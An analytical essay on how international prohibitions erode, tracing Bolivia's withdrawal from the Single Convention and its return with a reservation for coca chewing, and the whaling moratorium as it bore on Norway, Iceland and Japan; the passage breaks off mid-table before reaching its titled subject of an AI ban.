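# How international prohibitions erode: coca, cannabis, whaling and the durability of an AI ban

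## What a prohibition regime is and what counts as erosion

An international prohibition regime is an arrangement under which most states commit to outlawing an activity. It consists of a treaty, the bodies that run it, and a shared expectation that governments will keep the activity illegal at home. The bans on piracy, slavery and the non-medical trade in narcotic drugs are the usual examples. Some bans have held for generations, but others have weakened. Bolivia obtained an exception for the coca leaf, Uruguay, Canada and many American states set up legal cannabis markets, and Japan returned to commercial whaling. Erosion means any lasting loss of a regime's members, scope, compliance or moral authority, and it can happen while the treaty's wording stays the same.

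The standard account of these regimes is the political scientist Ethan Nadelmann's *Global prohibition regimes* (1990), which examines norms that forbid an activity in both international law and the criminal law of individual states, and that apply to private persons as well as governments. His cases include piracy, slavery, counterfeiting, drug trafficking, aircraft hijacking and the killing of endangered animals. The interests of powerful states shape such regimes, but Nadelmann argued that conscience, religious belief, compassion, fear and prejudice also help create them. Typically the ban mirrors the criminal law of the states that have dominated world politics, and the activity crosses borders. Both features affect how long a ban lasts. If a dominant state changes its own law, the regime no longer matches the law it was modeled on, and if the activity crosses borders, one state that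 refuses to conform can do damage well outside its own territory.

### The two treaties and the bodies that run them

For half a century before 1961, governments mostly regulated narcotic drugs rather than prohibiting them, according to Paoli, Greenfield and Reuter in *Change is Possible*. The older agreements licensed traders and required import certificates, but they left the growing of coca and cannabis alone because so many countries had always grown them. The 1961 Single Convention drew together nine earlier agreements, according to the legal scholar Neil Boister in *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, an introductory note for the United Nations. He writes that its drafters wanted to create a general duty to limit drugs to medical use, which no treaty had yet done. Article 4(c) created that duty by obliging every party to limit the production, trade, use and possession of the listed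 drugs "exclusively to medical and scientific purposes". Nearly all the later disputes over coca and cannabis stem from this requirement.

Four schedules list the drugs that the duties cover. Schedule I, the main one, includes opium, heroin, cocaine, coca leaf and cannabis, and carries the full set of controls. Schedule II has somewhat lighter rules on retail sale, for drugs such as codeine, and Schedule III exempts weak medical preparations from much of the paperwork. Schedule IV lists some Schedule I drugs, including heroin, that are considered especially dangerous. If a government thinks it necessary, it must ban these drugs even for ordinary treatment and allow only small amounts for research.

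Governments can move a drug between the lists without amending the treaty. An expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 governments that meets in Vienna, then decides by simple majority. Any party can appeal within ninety days to the UN's Economic and Social Council, whose decision is final. These votes can therefore widen or narrow the ban, and parties have no right to opt out of the result.

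The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), whose thirteen members serve as independent experts, monitors compliance. Governments send it yearly estimates of how much of each drug their patients and laboratories need, along with statistics on what they actually made, imported and used, and the board compares the two. It can ask a government to explain itself, report the matter to the other parties and, as its strongest measure, recommend that they stop shipping drugs to the offending country or buying from it. These embargoes are not binding because the negotiators in 1961 rejected a draft clause that would have made them so. The political scientist David Bewley-Taylor says that much of the board's leverage comes from naming and shaming. His *Politics and Finite Flexibilities* calls the embargo the board's "nuclear option", presumably because it would cut off medicines. The United States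 thought the compromise too weak. In 1962, as Boister recounts, it cast the only vote in the Economic and Social Council against a resolution in favour of the new treaty.

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, signed in Washington in 1946, fits the definition less closely because it has roughly half as many members as the drug treaty and began as a way of managing an industry. Its members meet in the International Whaling Commission (IWC). The working rules are in an annex called the Schedule, which is unrelated to the drug schedules. Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst* (1946), the Dutch government's copy of the convention, lists what the IWC may set there: protected species, seasons, closed waters, size limits and the maximum catch per season.

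The whaling ban is an application of that last power. The treaty itself does not outlaw whaling. In 1982 the IWC set the catch limit for commercial whaling at zero, as a pause to be reviewed later, and the ban is therefore called a moratorium. The limits took effect with the 1985/86 season on the open sea and the 1986 season on the coasts. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* (1998) show that the members, meeting in Oman that year, extended the pause by keeping the limit at zero and moving the dates in the catch tables forward. Any change to the Schedule needs a three-quarters majority, so states that want to lift the moratorium face the same high threshold as those that wanted it in 1982.

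### Lawful and unlawful ways out

A government that no longer wants to keep a ban has several lawful options. Amending the treaty is the most obvious, but it is close to useless when the members disagree. Under the Single Convention, a proposed amendment takes effect automatically if no party rejects it within eighteen months. A single rejection blocks that route, and the Economic and Social Council then decides whether to call a conference. *Balancing Treaty Stability and Change* (Jelsma, Boister and colleagues, 2018), which several advocates of drug policy reform helped to write, concludes that the result is "stasis on anything other than non-controversial issues". The one substantial revision, in 1972, was made through a conference that the United States had pressed for, and it mostly strengthened enforcement.

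A reservation is a statement a state makes on joining a treaty to exclude or change one of its own duties under that treaty. The Single Convention allowed some temporary reservations from the start. A country where people traditionally chewed coca could permit it for twenty-five years after the treaty came into force, a period that ended long ago. A state must seek permission for most other reservations, which fail if a third of the other parties, 62 states at today's membership, object within twelve months. Italy objected to Bolivia's reservation, warning that Bolivia's approach might set a precedent and undermine the legal framework against narcotics (text in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank).

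In the whaling convention, "objection" means something different and more useful to a reluctant government. A member can escape a new rule in the Schedule by objecting to it within ninety days, and it remains a member in good standing. The first objection gives other members a further ninety days to object. The procedure was in use by 1951, when the secretary's letter with the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The Above-Mentioned Convention* (1951) reported an objection to one of that year's changes and instructed governments to wait until the extra ninety days had run out.

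Withdrawal is simpler, because both treaties let a member leave by written notice without giving reasons. Under the Single Convention, withdrawal takes effect six to eighteen months after notice, depending on when in the year the notice arrives. Japan left the whaling convention this way. A state can normally make a reservation only when it joins, so a party that wants one later may withdraw and rejoin with the reservation, as Bolivia did.

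The least familiar route is inter se modification, in which some parties to a treaty agree to change it among themselves only, leaving their duties towards everyone else as they were. Article 41 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits this unless the treaty forbids it, provided the agreement does not affect the other parties' rights or obligations and does not depart from a provision essential to the purpose of the treaty as a whole. States have mostly used it to go further than a treaty requires, as when groups of countries agreed on nuclear-free zones that are stricter than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

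Jelsma and colleagues want to use it in the other direction, so that like-minded countries could produce and trade cannabis among themselves. Whether the law allows this depends on the Single Convention's purpose. The INCB considers the limit to medical and scientific use central to the system and without exception, which would mean the proposal fails the second condition. Supporters reply that the treaty's purpose, as stated in its preamble, is the health and welfare of mankind, and that a regulated market can serve it. Their argument is reasonable, but Boister's own account of the negotiations makes it harder to treat the medical limit as a detail, because the drafters had set out to create that limit.

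States can also erode a prohibition unlawfully, through open breach or non-enforcement. In an open breach, a state stays in the treaty but passes a law that contradicts it. In non-enforcement, the ban remains in national law, but the authorities stop applying it or let a province or state within the country license what it forbids. American officials have argued that a federal government still meets its treaty obligations if its own law keeps cannabis illegal. The INCB rejects this argument because the obligations cover a party's whole territory, and Bewley-Taylor agrees.

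States have considerable room to loosen a prohibition without leaving the treaty or breaching it. The drug treaties do not oblige a government to punish drug use as such, and on Boister's reading they do not clearly oblige it to criminalize possession for personal use either. Many countries have relied on this to stop prosecuting users. Jelsma and colleagues use the term "soft defection" for this practice of following the letter of the treaty while departing from its punitive spirit. They think it weakens the regime but also helps preserve it, because governments that have some flexibility in applying a rule have less reason to leave.

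### Four signs of erosion

Membership is the easiest sign of erosion to read. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists 186 parties to the amended Single Convention as of 30 April 2026. This total can miss erosion, because it stays the same when a country leaves and rejoins with an exception, although the ban then covers less.

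A measure of erosion therefore also has to cover the scope of the text, meaning the reservations, the amendments and the movement of drugs between schedules. By this measure, the drug regime grew in its first decades. New treaties in 1971 and 1988 extended it to psychotropic substances such as amphetamines, to money laundering and to the chemicals traffickers use to make drugs.

Compliance is harder to judge. The Single Convention places its duties on governments and leaves them to deal with individuals, so compliance depends on whether states legislate against the trade, enforce the law and report honest figures. Widespread drug use can show that a ban has poor results without showing that it is eroding. Cannabis has long been the most widely used illicit drug in the world, including in the years when nearly every government tried to suppress it.

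The remaining sign is whether violators still feel obliged to justify themselves. A government that breaks a rule and denies it still concedes that the rule counts, and theories of why norms weaken give a lot of weight to the point when a government instead calls the rule wrong and sees no need to explain itself. The tone among the other members matters too. For decades the Commission on Narcotic Drugs adopted its resolutions by consensus. In 2024 it put two of them to a vote, which the INCB (2026) calls the first time in the Commission's history and attributes partly to diverging views about duties under the treaties. A year later, all six resolutions went to a vote, according to *Vienna After Consensus* by IDPC, a network of groups that favour reform. The votes are weaker evidence of erosion than they might seem, because the subject in 2024 was harm reduction, meaning services that make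 drug use less dangerous, and states can disagree about that while agreeing that the trade should stay illegal.

These signs need not move together, as cannabis shows. By the end of 2018, Uruguay, Canada and several American states had legalized its recreational sale. Compliance was falling, yet almost every country belonged to the treaty and Article 4(c) had not changed since 1961. The justifications were mixed evidence. American officials invoked federalism and the flexibility of the treaties, and Uruguay invoked human rights, arguments that Bewley-Taylor and his colleagues call "untidy legal justifications". Canada admitted that its law would contravene the conventions and offered to work with its treaty partners on a solution. Jelsma and colleagues, writing shortly before Canada's law passed, had recommended almost exactly this, because a state that admits a breach and promises to repair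 it shows that treaties matter. Bewley-Taylor, a co-author of that recommendation, wrote two years later that Canada's admission had further undermined the regime's stability, since the pretence in Vienna had been easier to keep up while violators denied any breach.

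## Leaving a treaty to rejoin with an exception: Bolivia and the coca leaf

People in the Andes have chewed coca leaves or drunk them as tea for thousands of years. In *The World Health Organization coca review*, Martin Jelsma (2026) puts the leaf's cocaine content at 0.2% to 0.8% and compares the effect of chewing it to that of coffee. Jelsma works at the Transnational Institute (TNI), an Amsterdam group that campaigns for drug policy reform. Cocaine is made from the same leaf, and the Single Convention lists both in Schedule I. Article 4(c) allows only medical and scientific use, which rules out chewing.

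The treaty allowed for a gradual end to coca chewing. Under Article 49, a state could make a temporary reservation to permit it for up to twenty-five years, but only if chewing was traditional and lawful there at the start of 1961 (United Nations, 1975). Governments later disagreed about when the twenty-five years ended. Russia put the date for Bolivia at 2001, apparently counting from Bolivia's accession in 1976. But the article counts from the day the treaty first came into force, in December 1964, whenever a state joined, so the period ended in December 1989. Bolivia had no claim to it anyway, because it joined without making the reservation.

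The evidence behind the ban was poor. Jelsma (2011), in *Lifting the ban on coca chewing*, traces it to a UN commission of inquiry that briefly visited Peru and Bolivia and reported in 1950. Before the commission began work, its head told an interviewer in Lima that chewing caused "racial degeneration". The 1988 convention on drug trafficking made the law less clear, because it requires governments to take account of "traditional licit uses" of plants such as coca but leaves their earlier duties intact. Bolivia attached a reservation on coca to that treaty, and the other parties accepted it, but Bolivia had no such protection under the Single Convention. The INCB observed in 1994 that even coca tea was illegal under the treaties, although the negotiators had not intended that.

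Bolivia lived with this contradiction until 2009, when it adopted a new constitution under President Evo Morales, who had entered politics as the leader of a coca growers' union. Article 384 obliges the state to protect coca as cultural heritage and declares that the leaf is not a narcotic in its natural state. The constitution also gave the government four years to renounce or renegotiate any treaty that conflicted with it, according to *Bolivia Officially Returns as a Party to the 1961 Single Convention*, an article by Youngers for the Washington Office on Latin America (WOLA), which favours reform.

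### The amendment that eighteen states stopped

Bolivia first tried to change the treaty for everyone. In March 2009 it proposed deleting the two lines of Article 49 that deal with coca chewing. According to TNI's *Coca chewing out of the UN convention*, the Economic and Social Council agreed unanimously in July to put the proposal to the parties, who had eighteen months, until 31 January 2011, to object.

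The proposed amendment was perhaps too modest to work. It would have kept coca leaf in Schedule I and left the medical limit in Article 4(c) unchanged, so a strict reader could still have treated chewing as forbidden. Latvia came close to this point when it objected that the amendment would preserve a social habit that served no medical or scientific purpose.

The United States gathered a group of "friends of the convention" to oppose the change. By the deadline, eighteen states had objected, including every member of the G8. Bolivia's ambassador to the UN, Pablo Solón, later gave the number as seventeen, but Jelsma lists all eighteen by name. Three others, Egypt, Macedonia and Colombia, had objected but then withdrew their objections.

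Few of the objecting governments criticised coca chewing itself. Sweden, France, Italy and Estonia worried about a precedent or a "negative signal", and Mexico thought it unwise to start amending the treaty. The Council could still have called a conference, where a simple majority would have decided. Germany was willing to consider one, but most of the others preferred to avoid it, probably because any government could have brought its own amendments. Jelsma points out that the United States and Britain had proposed amendments before the 1972 revision. He also reads several of the objections as inviting Bolivia to keep breaking the treaty quietly, which seems right, since the governments that made them claimed to respect the custom.

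### Out of the treaty and back

On 29 June 2011, before the Council had settled the matter, Morales signed a law on leaving the convention. The government gave notice the same day, as the United Nations' *Bolivia (Plurinational State of): Denunciation* (2011) confirms. A notice that arrives by 1 July takes effect on the following 1 January, and a later one takes effect a year after that. If Bolivia had missed the cut-off, it would have had to stay until January 2013 and use up another of the four years its constitution allowed.

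At the United Nations' *Press Conference on Bolivia's Proposed Amendment to 1961 Narcotic Drugs Convention* (2011), five days before the withdrawal, Solón described a plan to leave and rejoin on the same day. Morales's letter asking to return, included in the United Nations' *Bolivia (Plurinational State of): Communication* (2012), reached the UN on 29 December 2011 and made the return conditional on the other parties accepting his reservation. Bolivia was instead outside the treaty from 1 January 2012 until 10 February 2013, although the law of June 2011 committed the government to observe the convention in the meantime.

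Morales's condition also meant that Bolivia would stay outside the treaty if a third of the parties objected to its reservation. An earlier briefing, UNGASS on Drugs' *Bolivia's denunciation of the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, had assumed that Bolivia would rejoin within a month and that the objection period would run afterwards. If a third of the parties had objected then, it would have been unclear whether Bolivia was a member without its reservation or not a member at all.

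In the reservation Bolivia keeps the right to allow "in its territory" traditional coca chewing and the use of the leaf "in its natural state" for cultural and medicinal purposes, such as tea. It also covers growing, trading and possessing coca "to the extent necessary for these licit purposes". The exception applies only within Bolivia. Exporting the leaf remains forbidden, as Youngers notes, and a Bolivian who carries leaves to Europe has no protection there. The words "in its natural state" exclude cocaine and probably many manufactured coca products, although the constitution provides for the leaf's industrial use. The restriction to "licit purposes" limits the area that growers may plant, and Bolivia promised to keep controlling cultivation to prevent drug production. Bolivia still got more than its amendment would have given it, because the reservation permits specific activities and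 the amendment would only have removed a deadline.

### Why fifteen objections were too few

Silence counts as consent under both of the procedures that Bolivia used. They differ in how many states have to break the silence.

| | Amendment, 2009–2011 | Reservation, 2012–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| States whose duties change | All parties | Bolivia |
| Time to object | 18 months | 12 months |
| Objections needed to block it | 1 | One third of the parties: 61 |
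| Objections received | 18 | 15 |
| Outcome | No automatic adoption | Permitted |

Sources disagree on the threshold, which was a third of the treaty's parties. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC 2013) counted 183 parties and put it at 61. Youngers and others counted 184, which makes it 62 when rounded up, and Solón had said 63. The figure of 61 is probably right, because the 184 parties in 2011 included Bolivia, which was not a member while the others were deciding.

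The twelve months for objections ran from 10 January 2012, when the UN circulated the reservation, to 10 January 2013. The United Nations' *Bolivia (Plurinational State of): Accession* (2013) lists the fifteen objectors: Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, Portugal, Russia, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. At least nine of them objected in the last eight days. Bolivia formally rejoined the day after the deadline, and the treaty came into force for it thirty days later.

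Opposition was about the same size both times, with just under 10% of the parties opposing the amendment and 8% objecting to the reservation. Ten states objected to both. Eight that had opposed the amendment, including Denmark, Ukraine and Malaysia, did not object to the reservation, while five others objected only to the reservation. If all twenty-three had objected to the reservation, they would still have been thirty-eight short of the number needed to block it.

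The thresholds differ for a good reason, since an amendment changes every member's duties and a reservation changes only one state's. An objector also keeps some protection, because it need not accept any duty towards the reserving state that the reservation affects. This right has very little effect on Bolivia when the exception applies only within its own borders. But the treaty's defenders may not have considered in 2011 that when a small group refuses every amendment, a dissatisfied member is left with only individual exceptions, which that group cannot veto.

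### The quarrel over the procedure

Several opponents argued that Bolivia's reservation should not have gone to a count of objections at all, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars late reservations. Sweden thought that leaving only to rejoin with a reservation was "a misuse of the procedure". Ireland considered it a breach of the rule against late reservations, and Finland denied that Article 50 of the Single Convention, which governs the count, could be used for this purpose. Italy invoked the duty to perform treaties in good faith. Romania made a similar complaint four days after the deadline but did not formally object.

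Russia and Portugal argued more narrowly that Article 49 was the special rule on coca chewing and that the time it allowed had run out.

Of the fourteen countries whose objections Verdragenbank prints (it omits the Dutch one), five criticised leaving the treaty in order to rejoin it, at least seven warned that more coca would mean more cocaine, and Germany gave no reason. A WOLA press release therefore overstated the case when it described most of the objections as attacks on the procedure. Only Sweden defended the eventual end of traditional use as an aim of the treaty.

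The INCB conceded more than most of these governments did, accepting in a July 2011 statement that the step might be in line with the letter of the treaty (UN Information Service, *International Narcotics Control Board Regrets Bolivia's Denunciation of the Single Convention*, 2011). But the board thought it contrary to the treaty's spirit, and warned that letting governments shed duties this way would undermine the integrity of the whole system.

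Bolivia's supporters replied that the treaty itself allows any party to leave and any state that wishes to join to ask for a reservation. They answered Russia and Portugal by citing the UN's official Commentary on the convention. As quoted in UNGASS on Drugs' *Objections to Bolivia's reservation to allow coca chewing in the UN conventions*, the Commentary allows a party to use Article 50 to reserve non-medical uses "without being subject to the time limits and restrictions provided for in article 49". That seems to settle whether Article 49's limits apply to such a reservation, but it leaves open whether an existing party may leave in order to rejoin as a new one.

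Bolivia's supporters mostly answered this objection by pointing to hypocrisy. Sweden had left a European convention on multiple nationality in 2002 and rejoined with a reservation, and Iceland had rejoined the IWC that year with a reservation. Sweden's conduct is embarrassing for Sweden, but it doesn't show that the practice is lawful. I think a better reply is that the other parties could have refused Bolivia's terms. They had a year to do so, and 168 of 183 did not object. Under many treaties, a state that leaves and returns can choose new terms more or less alone.

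 Silence is weak approval, since many of those governments may not have cared, but the treaty asks for nothing stronger.

Barrett (2011), of the International Centre on Human Rights and Drug Policy, argued that Bolivia would have breached several treaties it had ratified that protect Indigenous peoples if it had carried out the Single Convention as written. He considered a reservation the most proportionate way to resolve the conflict. His argument supports the exception for coca better than it supports leaving the treaty and rejoining to get it, but by 2011 objecting countries had already blocked the alternative, amending the Convention.

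### Copies, and more coca

So far, no state has borne out the INCB's fear. The list of parties in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961*, records no withdrawals, but it omits Bolivia's too, so that proves little. The accession dates are more useful, because a state that left and rejoined would have a recent one. Only Afghanistan, in 2015, and Palestine, in 2017, have joined since Bolivia returned. Neither had belonged to the amended treaty before, and neither made a reservation.

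In 2011 Jelsma thought that Peru, Argentina, Colombia and a few others might follow Bolivia in leaving the treaty and rejoining with an exception. They did not, and they had less need to. Peru has always kept a legal coca market, Argentina exempted chewing from its drug law in 1989 and Colombia allows traditional use in its Indigenous reserves, all without leaving the treaty. Bolivia's constitution had made it harder for the country to remain quietly inconsistent with the treaty in this way. Governments facing demands for legal cannabis did not take the Bolivian route either, although voters in Colorado and Washington approved legal sales in November 2012, while the period for objecting to Bolivia's reservation was still running. The only later change in the record was in Bolivia's favor, when Mexico withdrew its objection in 2018, citing recent developments in the international discussion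 of drugs.

The other prediction was that the reservation would lead to more coca. At the United Nations' *Press Conference by Bolivia on Amendment to Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (2011), Solón said that coca covered 30,400 hectares and that his government's target was 12,000. Cultivation then fell for five years in a row, including the years when Bolivia left and rejoined the treaty. It reached 20,200 hectares in 2015, the lowest figure since UNODC's surveys began in 2003 (UNODC, 2016). It then rose to 29,400 hectares in 2020, according to UNODC (2021), and to about 34,000 in 2024, about two-thirds more than in 2015, according to Ground News' *Bolivia exceeds the legal area under coca cultivation according to UNODC* (2025).

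The rise began three years after the reservation, which makes the reservation an unlikely cause. Other causes are more plausible, such as Bolivia's increase of its legal limit to 22,000 hectares in 2017. Colombia, which has no such reservation, reached a record in 2024, while the harvest in Peru fell for the third year running, according to LatinNews' *Peru bucks Andean trend of rising coca cultivation* (2026). The reservation also changed little in practice, because Bolivian law had allowed chewing, and some planting for it, long before 2013.

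The surveys cannot show that the reservation did no harm either. They measure the planted area from satellite images and field visits, not how much of the leaf people chew and how much goes to cocaine laboratories. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Bolivia had stayed in the treaty on the old terms. The figures do show that in 2024 growers planted about 12,000 hectares more than Bolivian law allowed. The reservation covers only the coca that lawful uses require, so a surplus this large is still a problem under the treaty. The centre-right government that took office in November 2025 has stepped up eradication, according to LatinNews' *Paz administration signals coca crackdown* (2026).

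### The WHO review

The reservation had protected Bolivia alone. In June 2023 the Bolivian government asked the WHO to review whether coca leaf belonged in the schedules, and Colombia backed the request a year later. In principle this was the easiest way to change the rule for everyone, because the Commission on Narcotic Drugs can take a drug off the list by majority vote, and neither a single objecting party nor a third of the parties can block it. But the Commission can act only on a WHO recommendation, so the change depended on the WHO's expert committee.

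The committee had already reviewed coca in 1992, when it found the leaf correctly listed because cocaine was easy to extract from it. A WHO study in 1995 then found no negative health effects from traditional use, and Jelsma says that the WHO left it unpublished after the United States threatened to cut its funding. For the new review, outside experts spent a year studying the scientific literature and found no evidence of clinically meaningful harm to public health or of significant potential for dependence. Fourteen medical experts, none of them from the Andes, met in October 2025 to consider this work.

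In December the WHO recommended no change to the leaf's status. The committee accepted that chewing the leaf and drinking coca tea posed no significant public health risk, and it recognized their cultural value. But it concluded that weaker controls could pose a serious risk to public health, because the leaf is easy and profitable to convert into cocaine and both cultivation and the cocaine market are growing. The committee also noted that some countries already exempt traditional use in their own law. The Commission held no vote on coca when it met from 9 to 13 March 2026, because a vote is necessary only when the WHO proposes a change. The WHO (2026) describes the Commission as having confirmed the leaf's status, which overstates its role, since no government had to make a decision.

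TNI published the fullest reply. It argues that "convertible", as a technical term in drug control, refers to chemicals that a manufacturer can transform into a drug, whereas cocaine is already in the leaf and a solvent only separates it. According to TNI, the committee had never applied this test to poppy straw, cannabis, khat or kratom. The complaint about inconsistency is fair, although the committee reasoned in much the same way about coca in 1992.

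TNI's second argument is stronger. The duties to control coca growing and suppress cocaine production are in separate articles of the 1961 and 1988 treaties, and they would remain if the leaf were removed from the list. The committee did not explain how removal would weaken them. TNI adds that a trafficker would need about 700,000 coca tea bags to make a kilogram of cocaine, at a cost far above the wholesale price. This settles the concern about exported tea, but not the concern about sacks of leaf near the fields, where TNI agrees that extraction is simple. A larger legal market might make diversion easier to hide there, and Bolivia's surplus gives the committee some reason to worry.

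The argument about national exemptions is the weakest of the three. The WHO says its decision does not affect traditional uses that national law permits, and in daily life that may be true. But only Bolivia has a treaty exception that covers these uses. Peru and Argentina permit them without one, and TNI reports that Andean migrants in Europe still face prosecution for possessing coca products.

TNI's *Conflicted over Coca Issue #4* found that many Indigenous communities were wary of the review because the spread of coca had brought conflict and hardship to their regions. TNI now suggests that sympathetic governments consider reservations, or agreements among themselves, instead of trying again to change the schedules.

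## Opting out and walking out: Japan and the whaling moratorium

Bolivia had to leave the drug treaty to obtain an exception, but members of the whaling convention only had to object to the moratorium in time. Norway objected after the 1982 vote and still hunts whales under that objection. Iceland and Japan came under the ban and later left the treaty. Iceland rejoined after ten years with a reservation, while Japan left in 2019 and has not rejoined.

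### A pause without an end date

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) grew from 14 members to 39 by 1983, and many of the newcomers had no whalers to protect, according to the political scientist Michal Kolmaš in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *When Shaming Fails*. At the 1982 meeting in Brighton, the members wrote the zero catch limit into the Schedule as paragraph 10(e), which also committed the IWC to assess the effect on whale stocks "by 1990 at the latest" and to consider other limits.

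The moratorium had no expiry date, so if members agreed on nothing in 1990, the catch limit would stay at zero. Changing the limit required three-quarters of the votes, which meant that a little over a quarter could keep the ban in place indefinitely. In 2006 the whaling countries and their allies won a vote, by 33 to 32, for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary, but the declaration did not change the catch limits.

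Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the paragraph in time. For all other members it took effect on 3 February 1983, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Peru withdrew its objection that July. Russia inherited the Soviet objection and has kept it, so it could start a commercial hunt without breaking the treaty. But a legal exemption matters only where a government still wants whaling, and Russia has not started a commercial hunt. Only Indigenous hunters in its far east take large whales.

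Japan maintains that the review promised for 1990 never took place, but the record in the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *捕鯨をめぐる情勢* (2025), a briefing on the state of whaling, is more mixed. In 1992 the IWC's scientists completed a cautious method for calculating catches, the Revised Management Procedure. The IWC's members then spent fourteen years negotiating an inspection system to go with it. An Irish chairman in 1997 and a Danish one in 2003 proposed compromises that would have let countries hunt in their own waters if they accepted limits on research whaling or an end to it. Australia, Britain and others would not pursue either proposal, and the talks stopped in 2006. The members had promised only to consider other catch limits, which they did at length. Japan's complaint is stronger as a charge of bad faith, since some governments seem never to have intended to approve a catch, whatever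 the scientists found.

### Norway's refusal and Iceland's second entry

Norway lodged objections to the zero catch limit in 1982 and, in 1985, to the IWC's decision to classify the minke whales of the north-east Atlantic as a protected stock. It paused its commercial hunt after the 1987 season, under threat of American sanctions, and resumed in 1993 with a catch of 157 minkes, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. The catch passed 700 in 2014 and was 507 in 2023.

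Because the moratorium did not apply to Norway, the other members could not accuse it of a breach and could only ask it to stop. They did so in 1995, 1996 and 1997, and the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1998-1* (1998) repeated the request while noting that Norway had raised its quota again. Even so, the hunt is only about a quarter of its size before the moratorium, when Norwegian whalers took an average of 2,000 minkes a year by the same campaign group's count.

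Iceland belonged to the IWC in 1982 but did not object to the moratorium within the ninety days allowed, and it left in 1992. In June 2001 it tried to rejoin with a reservation to paragraph 10(e), the moratorium clause, which would have given it the same freedom to hunt whales commercially that Norway had secured by objecting on time.

The whaling convention, unlike the drug treaty, has no rule on reservations, so the members also disagreed about who could decide whether to accept one. According to the International Whaling Commission's *2001 Annual Meeting* (2001), they voted 19 to 0, with three abstentions, against accepting Iceland's reservation. Sixteen others refused to take part because they thought the vote was illegal. The chairman seated Iceland as an observer, and the members upheld his ruling by 18 to 16.

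Iceland applied again in October 2002 with the same reservation, and promised to allow no commercial whaling before 2006, and none after that while the talks on inspection were making progress. A special meeting in Cambridge accepted it as a member on 14 October.

Nineteen governments then protested against the reservation, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *International Convention for the regulation of whaling* reproduces their notes. Italy, Mexico and New Zealand refused to treat Iceland as a party. Sweden instead declared that the whole treaty now applied to Iceland, including the ban. Iceland replied, correctly, that under the Vienna Convention an objection like Sweden's only removes the disputed paragraph from relations between the two countries, which was what Iceland wanted. Norway argued that the Cambridge vote had settled the matter for every member, because under the Vienna Convention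 an organization decides on reservations to its founding treaty.

Portugal made the best argument against Iceland's reservation, that Iceland could have objected to the moratorium in 1982 and had not. A country that can leave and return with a reservation can recover a right it gave up, as Iceland did after ten years away. The result also depended heavily on procedure, since the IWC had about fifty members at the time and nineteen objections would have kept the reservation out under the drug treaty's one-third rule. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006, the first year its promise allowed.

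### Research whaling

Japan objected to the moratorium in 1982, arguing that it had no scientific basis, and its fleet went on hunting. After talks with the United States, which could shut Japanese boats out of American fishing grounds, the government agreed in 1986 to withdraw the objection. The withdrawal took effect in stages between May 1987 and April 1988. By then the ninety-day period for objections had long passed, so Japan could not object again.

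Japan turned instead to Article VIII of the convention, which lets a government issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. The government sets the number itself, and the catch limits do not apply. Whalers must process the carcasses as far as practicable, so the meat can lawfully be sold. Even before the zero limits took effect, Japan's fisheries minister, Moriyoshi Sato, promised to maintain whaling "in the form of research or other forms". Butler-Stroud, who works for the charity Whale and Dolphin Conservation, cites the remark in *What Drives Japanese Whaling Policy?* (2016) as the start of a long campaign of resistance to the ban.

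Japan's fleet took 273 minke whales in the Antarctic in its first research season, 1987/88. Japan added the North Pacific in 1994 and more species later, and the catch peaked at 1,238 in fiscal 2005. The Fisheries Agency's yearly figures add up to about 17,600 whales under research permits between 1987 and 2019. Japan had formally accepted the ban, but it killed about as many whales as Norway, which had refused it and has taken a little over 17,000 since the moratorium began.

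The research clarified which whale populations mix off the Japanese coast, information the government now uses to set quotas, and tracked the recovery of humpback and fin whales in the Antarctic. The dispute was over whether those findings required killing so many animals.

### The 2014 judgment

Australia took that dispute to the International Court of Justice in May 2010, and New Zealand intervened on its side. The case concerned the second phase of the Antarctic programme, which began in 2005. The judges had to decide whether Japan had issued its permits "for purposes of scientific research", as Article VIII requires, not whether the moratorium was wise.

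On 31 March 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled, by twelve votes to four, that Article VIII did not cover Japan's whaling permits. The court accepted that the programme included work that could broadly be called scientific, but found that its design and execution were not reasonable for the aims Japan had given. The fleet took 103 Antarctic minkes in the 2012/13 season against an annual target of about 850, and it counted against Japan that it had neither changed the target nor explained how the research could succeed with so small a catch. The moratorium's zero limit therefore applied to the whales, and Japan had to revoke the permits.

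In *Hard Truths About Commercial Whaling in Japan* (2019), the Japanese fisheries specialist Komatsu interprets the judgment as finding that the programme was essentially a front for commercial whaling, which goes further than the court did. He also calls the ruling flawed because he considers the moratorium itself illegal, an argument that was hard for Japan to make after it had withdrawn its objection to the moratorium.

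The government accepted the ruling and sent no whalers to the Antarctic in the 2014/15 season. It then redesigned the programme, and from late 2015 it permitted the killing of 333 Antarctic minkes a year, about a third of the old target of 1,035 whales, under a plan due to run to 2027. The fleet filled that quota in each of the next four seasons. In the North Pacific, Japan cut its target from 380 whales to 217, then raised it to 304 in 2017.

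Japan also made a second lawsuit much harder. In October 2015 it told the United Nations that it no longer accepted the court's jurisdiction over disputes about living resources of the sea. A year later the IWC declared that countries would need its approval for research whaling, but as The Maritime Executive's *Whaling Commission Wants Control of Scientific Permits* pointed out, it had no power to enforce this. The judgment had led Japan to reduce its research whaling and justify it more carefully, but had not ruled it out. Japan could have carried on in this way for another decade.

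### The failed compromise of 2010

Japan's break with the IWC had been coming since the commission's 2007 meeting in Anchorage. Japan supported a quota for Alaska's Indigenous hunters and expected the United States to support a small hunt by Japanese coastal villages in return. When the United States voted against the Japanese request, Japan began to talk about leaving. Member governments then held three years of talks on the IWC's future.

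The chairman's draft of April 2010, which Komatsu says the United States and Japan really wrote, would have suspended the old quarrel for at least ten years. The whaling countries were to accept lower quotas under IWC control:

| | Existing quota | Proposed quota |
|---|---|---|
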